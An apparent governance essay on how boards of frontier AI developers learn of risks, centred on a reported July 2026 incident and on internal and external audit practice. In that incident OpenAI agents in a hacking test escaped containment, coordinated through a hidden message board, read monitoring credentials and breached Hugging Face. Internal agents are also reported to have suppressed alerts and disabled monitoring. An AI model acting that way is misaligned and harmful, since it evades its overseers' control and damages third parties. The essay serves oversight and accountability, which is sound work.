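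The journalist Keach Hagey reported two examples in 2025. Altman told the board that a joint OpenAI–Microsoft safety panel had approved three new features of GPT-4, but when Toner asked for the paperwork, she found that the panel had approved only one. On another occasion, Microsoft breached the safety process by testing GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval. Nobody mentioned this during a long board meeting, and one director learned of it only because an employee happened to ask about it as the director was leaving.

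OpenAI rejected the criticism. Bret Taylor, who became chair after the crisis, pointed to a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which conducted dozens of interviews and examined more than 30,000 documents. The review concluded that the old board had not acted out of concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. Taylor and Larry Summers, then a director, wrote in *The Economist* that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had been available for more than eight months.

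Their point about ChatGPT is reasonable, since few people expected it to become so popular. But if a rule had required management to tell the board about every public release in advance, management would not have had to guess which ones mattered. WilmerHale's conclusion is about why the directors dismissed Altman, so even if it is correct, Toner could still be right about what the board was not told. The firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, which is consistent with her account. OpenAI published only a summary of the review.

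Sworn testimony later showed how executives' complaints reached the board. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist and another of the directors who voted for the dismissal, testified in October 2025 in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk. The independent directors had asked him for a memo, and he sent them 52 pages accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. Most of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. Sutskever did not show Altman the memo because he thought Altman would find a way to make the problems disappear. He had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman.

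Sutskever waited even though he was a co-founder with his own seat on the board. A junior researcher would have had far more to fear. Sutskever also conceded that he had not checked some of the accusations with the people involved. WilmerHale found that the directors then acted without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond. The warning had reached the board without going through the chief executive, but the board needed someone independent to check it before deciding what to do.

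Musk's case went to trial in spring 2026. EyesOnOpenAI (2026), a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups, said in May that the trial was revealing new evidence of possible governance failures. The coalition was campaigning for California to revisit its agreement with OpenAI, and its complaint was more about the charity's mission and assets than about what directors knew.

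### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in a closed environment when agents found a way onto the internet and then into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI used only internally and never planned to release.

The agents had also begun using an internal software service as an improvised message board to leave one another notes. The table shows where the warnings went, according to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August.

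| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent used the message board, and there were cases of forbidden internet access | An internal team |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to the message board and the test behind it | On-call staff, who advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 4–6 July | Heavy use by agents crashed the service; responders found that agents had taken control of it, and made repairs | Incident responders and the software's maker, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board |
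| 7–13 July | Tests resumed, agents got out again and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI was unaware of the break-in |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a breach, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected | OpenAI did not know that its agents were responsible |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Security staff, who saw no link to Hugging Face yet |
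| 20 July | Investigators found the link | OpenAI's responders and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its role | The public |

In May, the team had already seen agents communicating and agents getting online, the two behaviors that later made the attack possible. OpenAI says it did not yet understand what this meant for its ability to contain the models, in a summary published the same day as the technical report, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

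On 27 June the warning reached people who could have acted on it. On-call staff traced the activity to the right test and found the message board, but advised against stopping. A hacking test is supposed to produce suspicious activity, so they may have thought this activity was part of the test. Better detection would not have helped, because the staff had found the problem and misjudged it.

When the outage occurred a week later, the leaders responsible for incident response still had not learned what the on-call staff had discovered. Responders fixed compromised software but did not deal with the agents that were cooperating to get out. The repairs erased the message board only as a side effect. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI believed it had solved the problem. Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the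 internet the next day.

The public record does not show when anyone first told OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee about the problem, or whether any director knew of it before 19 July. In its first announcement, dated 21 July and later updated, OpenAI (2026) said that it was regularly briefing the committee on new controls and their impact. By 24 July a spokesperson had told Fortune (2026) that the committee was overseeing the company's review. Executives also received regular reports once OpenAI understood the scale of the problem. OpenAI told the software's maker about one of the flaws on 6 July, so a supplier may have heard of the problem two weeks before the board did.

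OpenAI writes in its technical report that some of the early signs "could have" led to an earlier response, but in its summary that they "should have". It also concedes in the summary that weaknesses in escalation contributed to the incident. Almost everything known about the warnings in May and June comes from OpenAI. The company asked the outside investigators, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only 7 to 13 July, as Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

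### Fifty-four days and a quarterly meeting

Detection came on 19 July, 54 days after the first observation on 26 May. A committee that meets every quarter has about 91 days between meetings, so if the observation fell at a random point in that cycle, the chance of a meeting before 19 July would be 59%. But staff normally finish board papers in advance. If they close the papers two weeks before each meeting, the chance that the observation is included in the papers for a meeting before 19 July falls to 44%.

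Directors would have needed to hear sooner than that to prevent the breach. Agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, 46 days after the observation, and the chance of a properly prepared discussion before then is only 35%. The alert of 27 June came just 14 days before the break-in, too late to be included in the papers for any meeting before it. OpenAI's committee may meet more often than once a quarter, but even if it met monthly, with the same deadline for papers, it would probably have discussed that alert too late.

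These odds also assume that somebody would have put the observation in a board paper, but in May it probably looked like a curiosity in a training run. The larger failure was that a research team, the on-call staff and the incident responders each knew part of what had happened, and nobody with authority combined what they knew until agents had broken into another company. If one senior person had been responsible for reading a single log of unexpected agent behaviour, they might have recognised by early July that this was the third related event in six weeks.

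The committee could also ask for a list of every alert after which staff let a run continue. These decisions rarely appear in board papers because management doesn't regard them as incidents. Most will be correct, but a director who reads ten of them each quarter can judge whether staff are stopping runs readily enough.

### OpenAI's new escalation rules

OpenAI has since connected automated monitors, which read the models' written reasoning and check their actions, to a system that alerts staff. The rules contain two 30-minute limits:

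- The system aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor finds worrying activity.
- For the most severe alerts, which page staff at any hour, the people responding have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

If both limits hold, a dangerous run should stop within about an hour of the monitor's finding. That would have been fast enough to matter in July, when agents took almost 13 hours to go from their first foothold in Hugging Face's systems to administrator-level access across several parts of them. OpenAI is also building a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers a page. Hugging Face made a similar change after the breach, and severe alerts there now reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

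The more important change affects what happens when staff are unsure. On 27 June, on-call staff let the run continue even though they knew agents were behind the activity. Under the new rule, that knowledge would have been a reason to pause, because they could not have called the alert false. But the rule applies only to the most severe alerts, and somebody might have rated this one lower.

OpenAI says it is still developing the severity levels. They will cover attempts to get past a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and attempts to get around other companies' security. It also promises to specify which teams must respond, who can pause or end an activity, and who approves a restart. Clear authority over restarts might have helped on 7 July, when tests resumed before incident response leaders knew about the message board.

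OpenAI's monitors were not running on the tests that led to the breach. The company now requires them for all training by reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and all evaluations in which models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. OpenAI says its present system would have paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. But during the investigation OpenAI used hindsight to make its monitoring better at spotting this kind of behaviour, so the system might do less well on new kinds.

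Agents may also interfere with the alerts. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that in July, agents were able to read credentials belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) says OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. A month without alerts could therefore mean that the alerts had stopped working, so a committee should ask when someone last tested them.

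OpenAI lists four elements of the new protocol, and none of them mentions telling the board committee. Directors can't usefully contribute to a 30-minute decision, and nobody should wait for them. But the protocol needs a second deadline, perhaps 24 hours, for telling the committee's chair that staff have paused a run for a severe alert. The committee could then review each quarter how often staff met the 30-minute limits and how often dismissed alerts turned out to be real.

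### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, broke its internal policies, and "ignored or missed" signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. Bonta blames a culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety.

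A board needs different remedies for warnings that are missed and warnings that are ignored. OpenAI's own timeline suggests that both happened, since the leaders of incident response missed what the team had seen in May, while on-call staff considered the June alert and set it aside. Better monitoring and record-keeping would address missed warnings, but ignored ones call for rules that make it harder to carry on after a warning.

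According to the complaint, OpenAI claimed it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. But in OpenAI's own account, its alert on 19 July began the investigation, and it then contacted Hugging Face.

The state also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing but has refused to provide details of all the incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial, but a director should still want to know how many the committee had heard about and how soon.

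OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and dealt constructively with Bonta's office. On 16 September, OpenAI had introduced a framework for disclosing incidents. Reuters reports that the company promised in it to lean towards openness even when an incident's significance was uncertain. OpenAI could apply the same standard to what it tells its directors.

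Bonta wants the court to order safer testing, make OpenAI give up any profits from unlawful conduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. No court has ruled on the claims. The OpenAI Foundation, whose board includes the safety committee, is a defendant, so the case could eventually bring out documents showing what the committee knew in June and July.

### The dismissed researchers' letter

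In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. On 8 October they published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other bodies that advise OpenAI. The researchers wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly or work with outside experts.

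They deny leaking to the press or dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They say the company was still writing its policies on the investigation while it was under way, and that Korbak tried to follow the policies in place at the time. Balesni was negotiating with other companies to keep models' reasoning readable by humans and, according to the letter, discussed this work with board members and senior executives. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. The letter says that she asked for this access to be removed, and that when she later opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes.

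OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They say an investigation found that the three researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, but they do not say what the three did. They describe a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter covers, and say they have never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They also repeat the company's commitment to bring in outside safety assessors.

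Korbak said in a post that OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing (quoted in The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings about losing the ability to monitor what models think. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

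Outsiders cannot tell who is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without exposing confidential information, and working on safety does not exempt an employee from confidentiality rules. But the effect on other staff depends on what they believe happened. An engineer who thinks OpenAI dismissed Korbak for talking to an outside investigator may keep quiet about the next odd result, even if the dismissal was justified.

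Besides reading the letter, the committee could ask to see the evidence from the company's investigation and have a lawyer who does not work for management review it. It could also require the company to get its consent before dismissing anyone who has recently raised a safety concern with directors. The researchers ask for something simpler, a clear statement of how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Publishing those rules would take OpenAI little effort, and staff would no longer have to guess what might get them dismissed.

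### Fears that staff voice elsewhere

Employees who do not trust internal channels, or who have used them without result, may go to the press or social media. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon said many executives and senior researchers use measured language in public but express the same fear in private. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed. Directors therefore need to know whether executives and researchers are as candid with them as they are in private.

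On 24 November Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some expected to fix the problems, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements might delay its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down too, but that keeping a model inside the company does not by itself make it safe.

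A committee can't tell from a news story how common these views are, or whether the people who hold them know the models well. It could find out with an anonymous survey of the technical staff. Directors would write the questions and see the answers before management does. One question could be whether the employee would release the company's strongest model today.

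## How internal audit checks risk management

Escalation works only if somebody notices a problem and reports it. Internal auditors also examine controls that nobody has complained about, and tell the board whether those controls are adequate and working. The profession's current rules are the Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), which replaced a 2017 version in January 2025, according to Grant Thornton's *New Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024). They cover both a company's own auditors and outside firms it hires to do internal audits.

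Last year, a hypothetical frontier developer released four new models and 1,200 smaller updates, such as retrained versions or changed filters. Before a new model is released, the company's safety framework requires tests for dangerous capabilities, a written review by the risk team, and an executive's signature. An update needs a shorter set of tests and a manager's approval. The board's safety committee wants to know whether every release passed the required checks.

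### The charter and the reporting line

The auditors' authority comes from a charter, which the chief audit executive drafts and the board approves. It sets out what the auditors may examine and whom they report to, and it should also cover their access to records, systems and staff. The invented developer's charter names unreleased models and research systems. Without that wording, the head of research could argue that the auditors are there to check the accounts and have no right to read test logs.

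Under the standards, the chief audit executive reports directly to the board, which authorises that person's appointment and removal. The board and the chief audit executive should meet without other executives present at least once a year, and the Institute of Internal Auditors considers quarterly meetings a leading practice. The chief audit executive often reports to the chief executive on administrative matters such as expenses.

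The standards ask the board only to "provide input" on the chief audit executive's pay and performance review, so other executives could still punish an unwelcome audit with a smaller bonus. A safety committee can prevent this by setting the pay itself.

### From a list of everything to a plan

Auditors often begin by listing every part of the company they could examine, a list they call the audit universe. Gomez and colleagues build this list by tracing how a risk could turn into harm and marking the points where a control should stop it. For the risk that outsiders use a model in a catastrophic cyberattack, they identify five things to audit: tests of the model's hacking skills, filters on its output, monitoring after release, incident response, and the decision to release.

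Auditors usually can't cover a full list in a year, so the chief audit executive ranks the items by how much risk remains after existing controls and drafts a plan. The sample plan in Gomez and colleagues' paper allots 100 days each to the hacking tests and the filters, and 80 days to incident response.

The standards require a new risk assessment at least once a year, and the board must approve the audit plan and any significant changes to it. If the plan omits a high-risk area, the chief audit executive must explain why. The Institute of Internal Auditors suggests listing for directors the audits that would come next if the budget were larger.

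At the hypothetical developer, the chief audit executive schedules the release audit for the first quarter. An audit of the company's protection against model theft would have to wait a year unless the committee paid for two more auditors, which it agrees to do.

### Testing the design, then the operation

The auditors need criteria before they test anything. They must use the company's own criteria if these are adequate, and otherwise work out better ones with the board or senior management. If a framework required only "appropriate" testing, nobody could tell whether a release had met the requirement. This developer's framework names the tests, the reviewers and the deadline, so the auditors can use it as their criteria.

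To test the design, the auditors follow one release from start to finish and ask what would happen if somebody skipped a step. They learn that staff record approvals in one system and send updates to customers through another, which does not check the first. An engineer in a hurry could release an unapproved update. This is a weakness in the control even if no engineer has ever done so.

To test how risk management operated over the year, the auditors examine all four new models in full. Gomez and colleagues suggest comparing cryptographic fingerprints to check that a company released the same model it tested. These fingerprints are short codes calculated from a file, and they change if the file does. The fingerprints match for all four models, but the risk team finished its review of one model six days after launch.

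Checking 1,200 updates by hand would take too long, so the auditors draw a random sample of 59 from the approval system. In all 59 cases, staff ran the tests and a manager approved the update before release.

### What 59 clean cases can support

The sample size of 59 comes from ordinary statistics, since the standards do not prescribe one. If a control fails in a share *p* of cases, it works in a randomly chosen case with probability 1 − *p*, and a random sample of *n* cases contains no failure with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*.

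If auditors examine a sample of 59 updates and find that none missed its checks, they can report with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%. If the rate were 5%, a sample of that size would be clean with probability 0.95^59, or about 4.8%. To report a rate below 1% with the same confidence, they would need 299 clean cases, because 0.99^299 is just under 5%. For fairly large *n*, *n* clean cases support a failure rate below about 3/*n*.

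| Clean cases, with no failures | Failure rate they support at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 4 | Below 53% |
| 12 | Below 22% |
| 59 | Below 5% |
| 299 | Below 1% |

A clean sample is weaker evidence than it may sound in a board paper. If 12 of the 1,200 updates had missed their checks, a rate of 1%, a sample of 59 would still contain no failures about 55% of the time. If the auditors had found a single failure among the 59, they could have concluded only that the rate was below about 8%.

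The calculation is of little use when releases are few. The auditors can check all four new models and know exactly what happened last year, but the committee also wants to know whether it can trust the process next time. A process that failed half the time would still produce four clean releases in a row one time in 16. At four models a year, the company would need almost 15 years to collect 59 cases, and by then it would have changed the process many times. For rare releases, the design of the control therefore matters more than its record, and a system that blocks the release of unapproved models is better evidence than complete files for four releases.

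The calculation also assumes that the list includes every case and that the records show every failure. Staff who deliberately skip checks may falsify the records or leave cases off the list. Suppose 5% of updates missed their checks, but false records hid four out of five of those failures. Auditors would then see a failure rate of only 1%, and a sample of 59 would more likely than not contain no visible failure. If staff left all the unchecked updates off the list, auditors would find no failures even if they examined every case on it.

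The auditors therefore get a second list, from the system that sends updates to customers. It contains 1,209 updates. The nine extra updates were urgent fixes that on-call engineers had released at night without tests or approval, assuming that the rule did not cover emergencies. The failure rate was below 5%, but no sample from the approval system could have included these nine.

Auditors can also choose cases that look suspicious, such as releases that went out days before a competitor's launch. This makes them more likely to catch deliberate failures, but they can't use the results to estimate the failure rate for all releases.

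### The finding, the reply and the follow-up

An audit finding describes a gap between the criteria and what the auditors found. The Institute of Internal Auditors expects auditors to look for the root cause, work out the possible effects and rank each finding by significance. The finding on the nine updates might look like this.

| Part of the finding | Content |
|---|---|
| Criteria | Staff test every update and a manager approves it before release |
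| Condition | Nine of 1,209 updates reached customers without tests or approval |
| Root cause | The release system does not check for approval, and the rules do not mention emergencies |
| Possible effect | An untested update could disable a safeguard without anyone noticing |
| Grade | High |
| Recommendation | Make the release system block any update without an approval |
| Management's reply | Agreed, except that an on-call manager may approve an urgent security fix, with full tests within 24 hours |
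| Owner and deadline | Head of engineering, 30 June |

Nine updates are a small share of the total, but the auditors grade the finding "high" because nothing would have stopped a more dangerous update. They write a separate finding about the late review. In answer to its question, they tell the committee that not every release passed its checks.

Management decides how to fix the problem. In this case, the auditors accept the exception for urgent fixes, because leaving a known security hole open overnight could be worse than a day without full tests. If they had disagreed with management, the chief audit executive would have tried to settle the matter with senior management, and each side could have attached a statement to the final report.

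The auditors must also confirm that management did what it promised. In July they try to release a harmless but unapproved update in a copy of the system, and the system blocks it. They compare the two lists again for the weeks since the repair.

If the head of engineering had missed the deadline, the auditors would have had to get an explanation. The chief audit executive would then have judged whether the risk from the delay exceeded the company's risk tolerance. If it did, and senior management failed to resolve the problem, the chief audit executive would have had to take it to the board. The chief audit executive can't order the repair, so the process depends on directors willing to press the executives.

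### The case for auditors at AI developers

Schuett argues that internal auditors could help frontier developers by finding risk management that doesn't work, giving the board a more accurate picture, and acting as a contact for whistleblowers.

The first argument, which is the most developed, concerns model evaluations. A company may not test for a dangerous capability, so auditors could examine how it chooses its tests and ask the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, what tests other developers run. Researchers may interpret their own results too generously, so auditors could sit in on their discussions and challenge their interpretations. Auditors could try to predict later results from earlier ones to learn how far results generalise. Those with enough technical skill could also test whether a model deceives its evaluators.

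Some of these tasks go well beyond the release audit in the example. An auditor who runs deception experiments is doing safety research, which somebody else would then need to check. Schuett's suggestions about compliance with the safety framework are closer to normal auditing. Frameworks contain promises to pause when safeguards are inadequate, but a pause is expensive, so the people involved have a strong incentive to conclude that the safeguards are good enough. Auditors could attend the meetings, interview staff and read the documents to see how the company reached that conclusion.

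To show how internal audit could help whistleblowers, Schuett imagines an engineer who sees early signs that a model is seeking power and whose research lead threatens to dismiss them for speaking up. An internal auditor is independent of the research lead but still works for the company, so the engineer can explain the problem without taking secrets outside. Schuett concedes that this is not a typical role for internal audit. It could still help at a company like OpenAI, where three dismissed researchers say that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside experts. But staff would have to believe that management cannot find out who spoke to the auditors.

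Schuett also describes three limits:

- Auditors add friction. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks auditors would probably have found flaws that delayed the release by further weeks or months.
- Senior managers can capture the auditors through informal influence, even when the reporting line is correct on paper.
- The benefits depend on individuals who are able and willing to find problems, and few people know both auditing and AI.

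Schuett answers the first point by arguing that delay can be in a company's own interest. Alphabet, for example, lost about $100 billion in market value after its Bard chatbot made mistakes in a public demonstration. This example is not very convincing, because an audit of catastrophic-risk controls would probably not have caught a chatbot's factual errors. A better argument is that a delay is useful if the audit has found a real flaw, because the company would rather learn of it before release.

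Schuett concludes that the benefits outweigh these limits, but expects that regulation will eventually be necessary because companies should not be able to judge their own work. The argument is based on reasoning and on experience in other industries. There was no direct evidence from AI companies when Schuett wrote, because no frontier developer seemed to have an internal audit function.

### What to audit

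Gomez and colleagues take up the practical questions that Schuett left open. They start with scope, and divide possible audits into three levels.

At the model level, auditors check whether tests of dangerous capabilities are accurate and whether filters withstand attempts to get around them. These audits give the most direct evidence about what a model can do. But they are the most expensive and disruptive, and their results go out of date fastest, because users keep finding new ways past the filters. They also don't show whether someone could steal the model.

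System-level audits cover the technology and teams around the model, including access controls, logs, monitoring and incident response. Auditors can use established cybersecurity methods, and the results last longer. These audits can establish whether the company would notice if a user got past the model's restrictions, but not how often users succeed.

Governance-level audits examine who decides, what information they have, and whether anyone can overrule them. They are the cheapest kind because auditors mostly read documents and interview people, and decision-making structures change slowly. But good paperwork can hide poor controls. Gomez and colleagues point to Equifax, the credit-reporting company hackers breached in 2017, which had risk registers and policies for handling incidents but did not patch known weaknesses.

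The invented release audit combines two levels. The auditors asked a question about governance, but they found the nine unapproved updates by comparing records from two technical systems. If they had checked only minutes and signatures, they would have found just the late review. A developer with a small audit team could start with questions like this one, which need little knowledge of machine learning but still test what staff actually did.

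### Whose staff should do it

A company can employ its own internal auditors, hire an outside firm to do all the internal audit work, or combine the two. Its own auditors know the systems and stay long enough to see whether fixes last. They also work within the company's existing security controls, so no sensitive data has to leave the company. But outsiders may not trust their conclusions, and the company may struggle to find people who understand both AI and auditing.

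An outside firm can start quickly and brings tested methods, but it knows less about how the company works. It also requires the most sharing of sensitive information outside the company. It may have a conflict of interest if it also sells the company consulting or software.

Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent chief audit executive inside the company who brings in outside specialists for particular audits. The most secret material can then stay with the company's own auditors. This arrangement takes more coordination, and the company has to be clear about who is responsible for each finding.

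A company that outsources internal audit can bring it in-house later. Monzo, a British digital bank, outsourced its whole internal audit function in 2018, later shared the work with an outside firm, and had brought most of it in-house by 2024. A frontier developer that needs internal audit quickly could do the same, provided that the outside firm starts with subjects such as approvals and incident procedures, which it can audit without access to the models.

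### How often to look

The company has to decide how often to revise the audit plan and how often to repeat each audit. Revising the plan takes few resources, mostly the chief audit executive's time. Gomez and colleagues consider an annual plan with periodic updates, for example every quarter, the minimum for a frontier developer.

Audit priorities can change quickly. In August 2025 Anthropic reported cyberattacks in which people were still closely directing its model. In November it reported a state-sponsored campaign in which AI had done 80–90% of the work. An audit plan that the board approved in the summer might have given too little time to cyber risk by the end of the year.

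Across industries, auditors typically return to high-risk areas every year, moderate ones every one to two years, and low-risk ones every two to three. Gomez and colleagues would keep yearly audits for governance and stable systems, and use quarterly or half-yearly audits for fast-changing areas after a serious incident or when a model crosses a risk threshold. More frequent audits would take too much time from the safety staff who must answer auditors' questions.

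When something unexpected happens, auditors can do a rapid review in six to eight weeks, but it gives only limited assurance. Even that is slow for an AI company. If auditors had begun such a review on 26 May 2026, when an OpenAI team first saw agents using the improvised message board, they would have finished between 7 and 21 July. The agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. A company can't rely on audits to warn it of an incident in progress, although an earlier audit of how staff handled alerts might have found the weakness beforehand.

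Automated checks are faster, because a program could compare the approval list with the release list every night and report any mismatch in the morning. Gomez and colleagues think this continuous auditing suits system-level controls, but it needs specialist engineers and secure handling of large amounts of data, and someone also has to audit the program.

### What auditors need to see

The conclusions auditors can reach depend on what the company shows them. Gomez and colleagues distinguish four kinds of information, each of which would have added something different to the release audit.

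| Kind of information | Examples | What it adds to the invented audit | How sensitive it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes, policies | Who must approve a release | Fairly low |
| Procedural | Written procedures, system documentation | How the approval and release systems are supposed to work | Moderate, because it could help an attacker |
| Operational | Interviews, incident records, walk-throughs | Why engineers skipped approval at night | Medium to high |
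| Technical | Logs, test results, model files | The nine updates missing from the approval list | Highest |

Auditors who have only the first two kinds can judge what a control is meant to do, but not whether it works. The most sensitive kind is often the most useful, but a developer has good reason to protect it. A stolen model could cause the harm that the controls exist to prevent, and each additional person with access makes theft slightly easier.

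Gomez and colleagues propose to limit internal auditors' access by role, whereas the profession normally holds that auditors should have unrestricted access to whatever they need. Generalist auditors would read policies and governance documents on ordinary company systems. Only technical specialists would see model files, detailed test results or evidence from security incidents, and they would do so in a clean room.

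A clean room is a computing environment in which people can examine material but not take it away. It has no connection to outside networks, users can't copy text or attach a drive, and the system records everything they do. For the most sensitive items, such as the keys that protect model files, an auditor might have to work in a secure room at the company's headquarters. The company can also limit how long access lasts and how many queries an auditor may run. OpenAI used both limits when it let Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, read the private reasoning of two of its models.

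These restrictions are compatible with the professional standards if the audit team as a whole can see everything it needs, even though individual auditors cannot. Many tests also need less access than they seem to. For example, an auditor can compare the fingerprints of the tested and released models without opening either file.

The greater danger is that the people being audited decide what the auditors may see. The head of security probably runs the clean room, and may also be responsible for a control that the auditors want to test. The Institute of Internal Auditors treats slow answers and restricted access as interference. If the auditors can't resolve a restriction with management, the chief audit executive must take it to the board. The final report must explain any limits that remain, and Gomez and colleagues say the auditors should then claim only limited assurance.

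### Skills, delay and dependence on the company

Auditors may not understand the technology, and the standards allow them to take on only work for which they have, or can obtain, the necessary skills. A chief audit executive can hire specialists or borrow researchers from other teams. But an auditor who was responsible for an activity in the past 12 months cannot give assurance on it. With a new model roughly every 110 days, a researcher who moves to the audit team could not audit their own work on about the last three models.

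The objection that internal auditors lack technical expertise is strong for model-level audits, because an accountant can't judge whether a biology test is hard enough. But much of the other audit work, such as finding that a review came six days late, doesn't require training in machine learning.

A capable AI model could read all 1,200 approval records instead of a sample of 59, which would remove the sampling error. Records could still be false or missing, and the auditors would need to check a random sample of the model's conclusions.

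Whether an audit delays a launch depends on when it takes place. The release audit looked back at the previous year and delayed nothing, although it took time from engineers and the risk team. An audit that a model must pass before launch can delay that launch. Gomez and colleagues point out that many developers already build outside evaluations into their release process, so extra checks at that stage would be less of a burden than they might be elsewhere. A developer can avoid most of the delay by having its auditors examine the release process between launches and leaving the decision on each model to management and the board.

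Auditors' dependence on the company that pays them is harder to deal with, though the standards contain several protections. The board approves the auditors' budget, and the chief audit executive should avoid tying auditors' pay to the number of problems they find, or mainly to the opinions of the managers they audit. The standards also warn that financial ties such as investments can create a conflict of interest. This matters at AI companies, where employees often own shares worth far more than their salaries. An auditor whose shares would lose value if a release were delayed has a personal reason to understate the severity of a finding, so a developer could pay its auditors entirely in cash.

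Internal auditors are still not independent of the company. Reporting to the board offers little protection if the chief executive controls the board, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta. Hiring an outside firm does not solve the problem if the company chooses and pays the firm. Schuett therefore treats outside assessors as a necessary complement to internal auditors.

### What developers disclose

Developers have published little about internal audits of catastrophic risk. Stelling and colleagues scored what 12 companies' safety frameworks promised about internal audit:

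- Microsoft scored highest, at 50%. Its framework is subject to the company's "independent internal audit", but it is unclear whether the auditors assess AI risks and controls or only check that staff follow procedure.
- G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, scored 25% for promising independent internal audits of compliance with its policy.
- Anthropic also scored 25%. It mentioned internal compliance reviews and independent validation of its risk assessments, but did not specify an internal audit function.
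- Google DeepMind and xAI scored 10% for general references to internal reviews.
- OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, Nvidia, Magic, Naver and Cohere scored zero.

A company may have internal auditors whom its safety framework doesn't mention. OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework* still gives them no role.

Anthropic has a team whose job is to show how the company's alignment methods could fail, and in 2025 Anthropic published that team's review of its pilot report on sabotage by its models. This is closer to an audit than most of what developers disclose, since one group publicly criticised another's work. But the team is a research team that does not report to the board, and it reviewed an argument about a model's behaviour. It did not check whether the company had followed its own release rules.

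## Proposed standards for outside audits

Internal auditors work for the company they examine, and Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, consider them too dependent on it to provide credible assurance by themselves. An outside auditor could be more convincing, but there is no agreed way to audit a frontier developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the lack of standardised external audits as one reason outsiders have done little to assess whether developers follow their safety frameworks.

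### What an auditor needs

ISAE 3000 is accountants' general standard for giving assurance on subjects other than past accounts, such as a company's carbon emissions. BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* argues that it suits AI too, although BABL AI sells AI audits and would benefit if companies agreed. The standard separates five roles. The company is responsible for whatever the auditor examines. The company or a separate expert measures it against the criteria. Somebody, perhaps the company or a regulator, commissions the work. The auditor gives a conclusion, and the intended users rely on it.

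Suppose a board committee hires a firm to check whether researchers tested every new model's ability to help with biological weapons before release. The firm needs criteria that two competent auditors would apply in much the same way, such as "staff run the full test on the final version at least a week before release". It also needs enough evidence, including test logs and release records as well as a manager's statements. Its staff must understand both auditing and the tests, and must not stand to gain from a particular finding. The report also needs a named recipient, because a customer worried about its data wants different information from a director deciding on a release.

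The criteria are the weakest part of outside audits for frontier AI. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that no accepted set is detailed enough. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), which draws on pilots and expert interviews, describes current standards as inconsistent and largely private.

### The "Frontier AI Auditing" proposal

Brundage and colleagues expect an outside auditor to check whether a company's claims about safety and security are true, and to judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both require deep, secure access to non-public information. Testing a model through the same interface as ordinary customers is therefore not an audit of the developer, however good the tests are.

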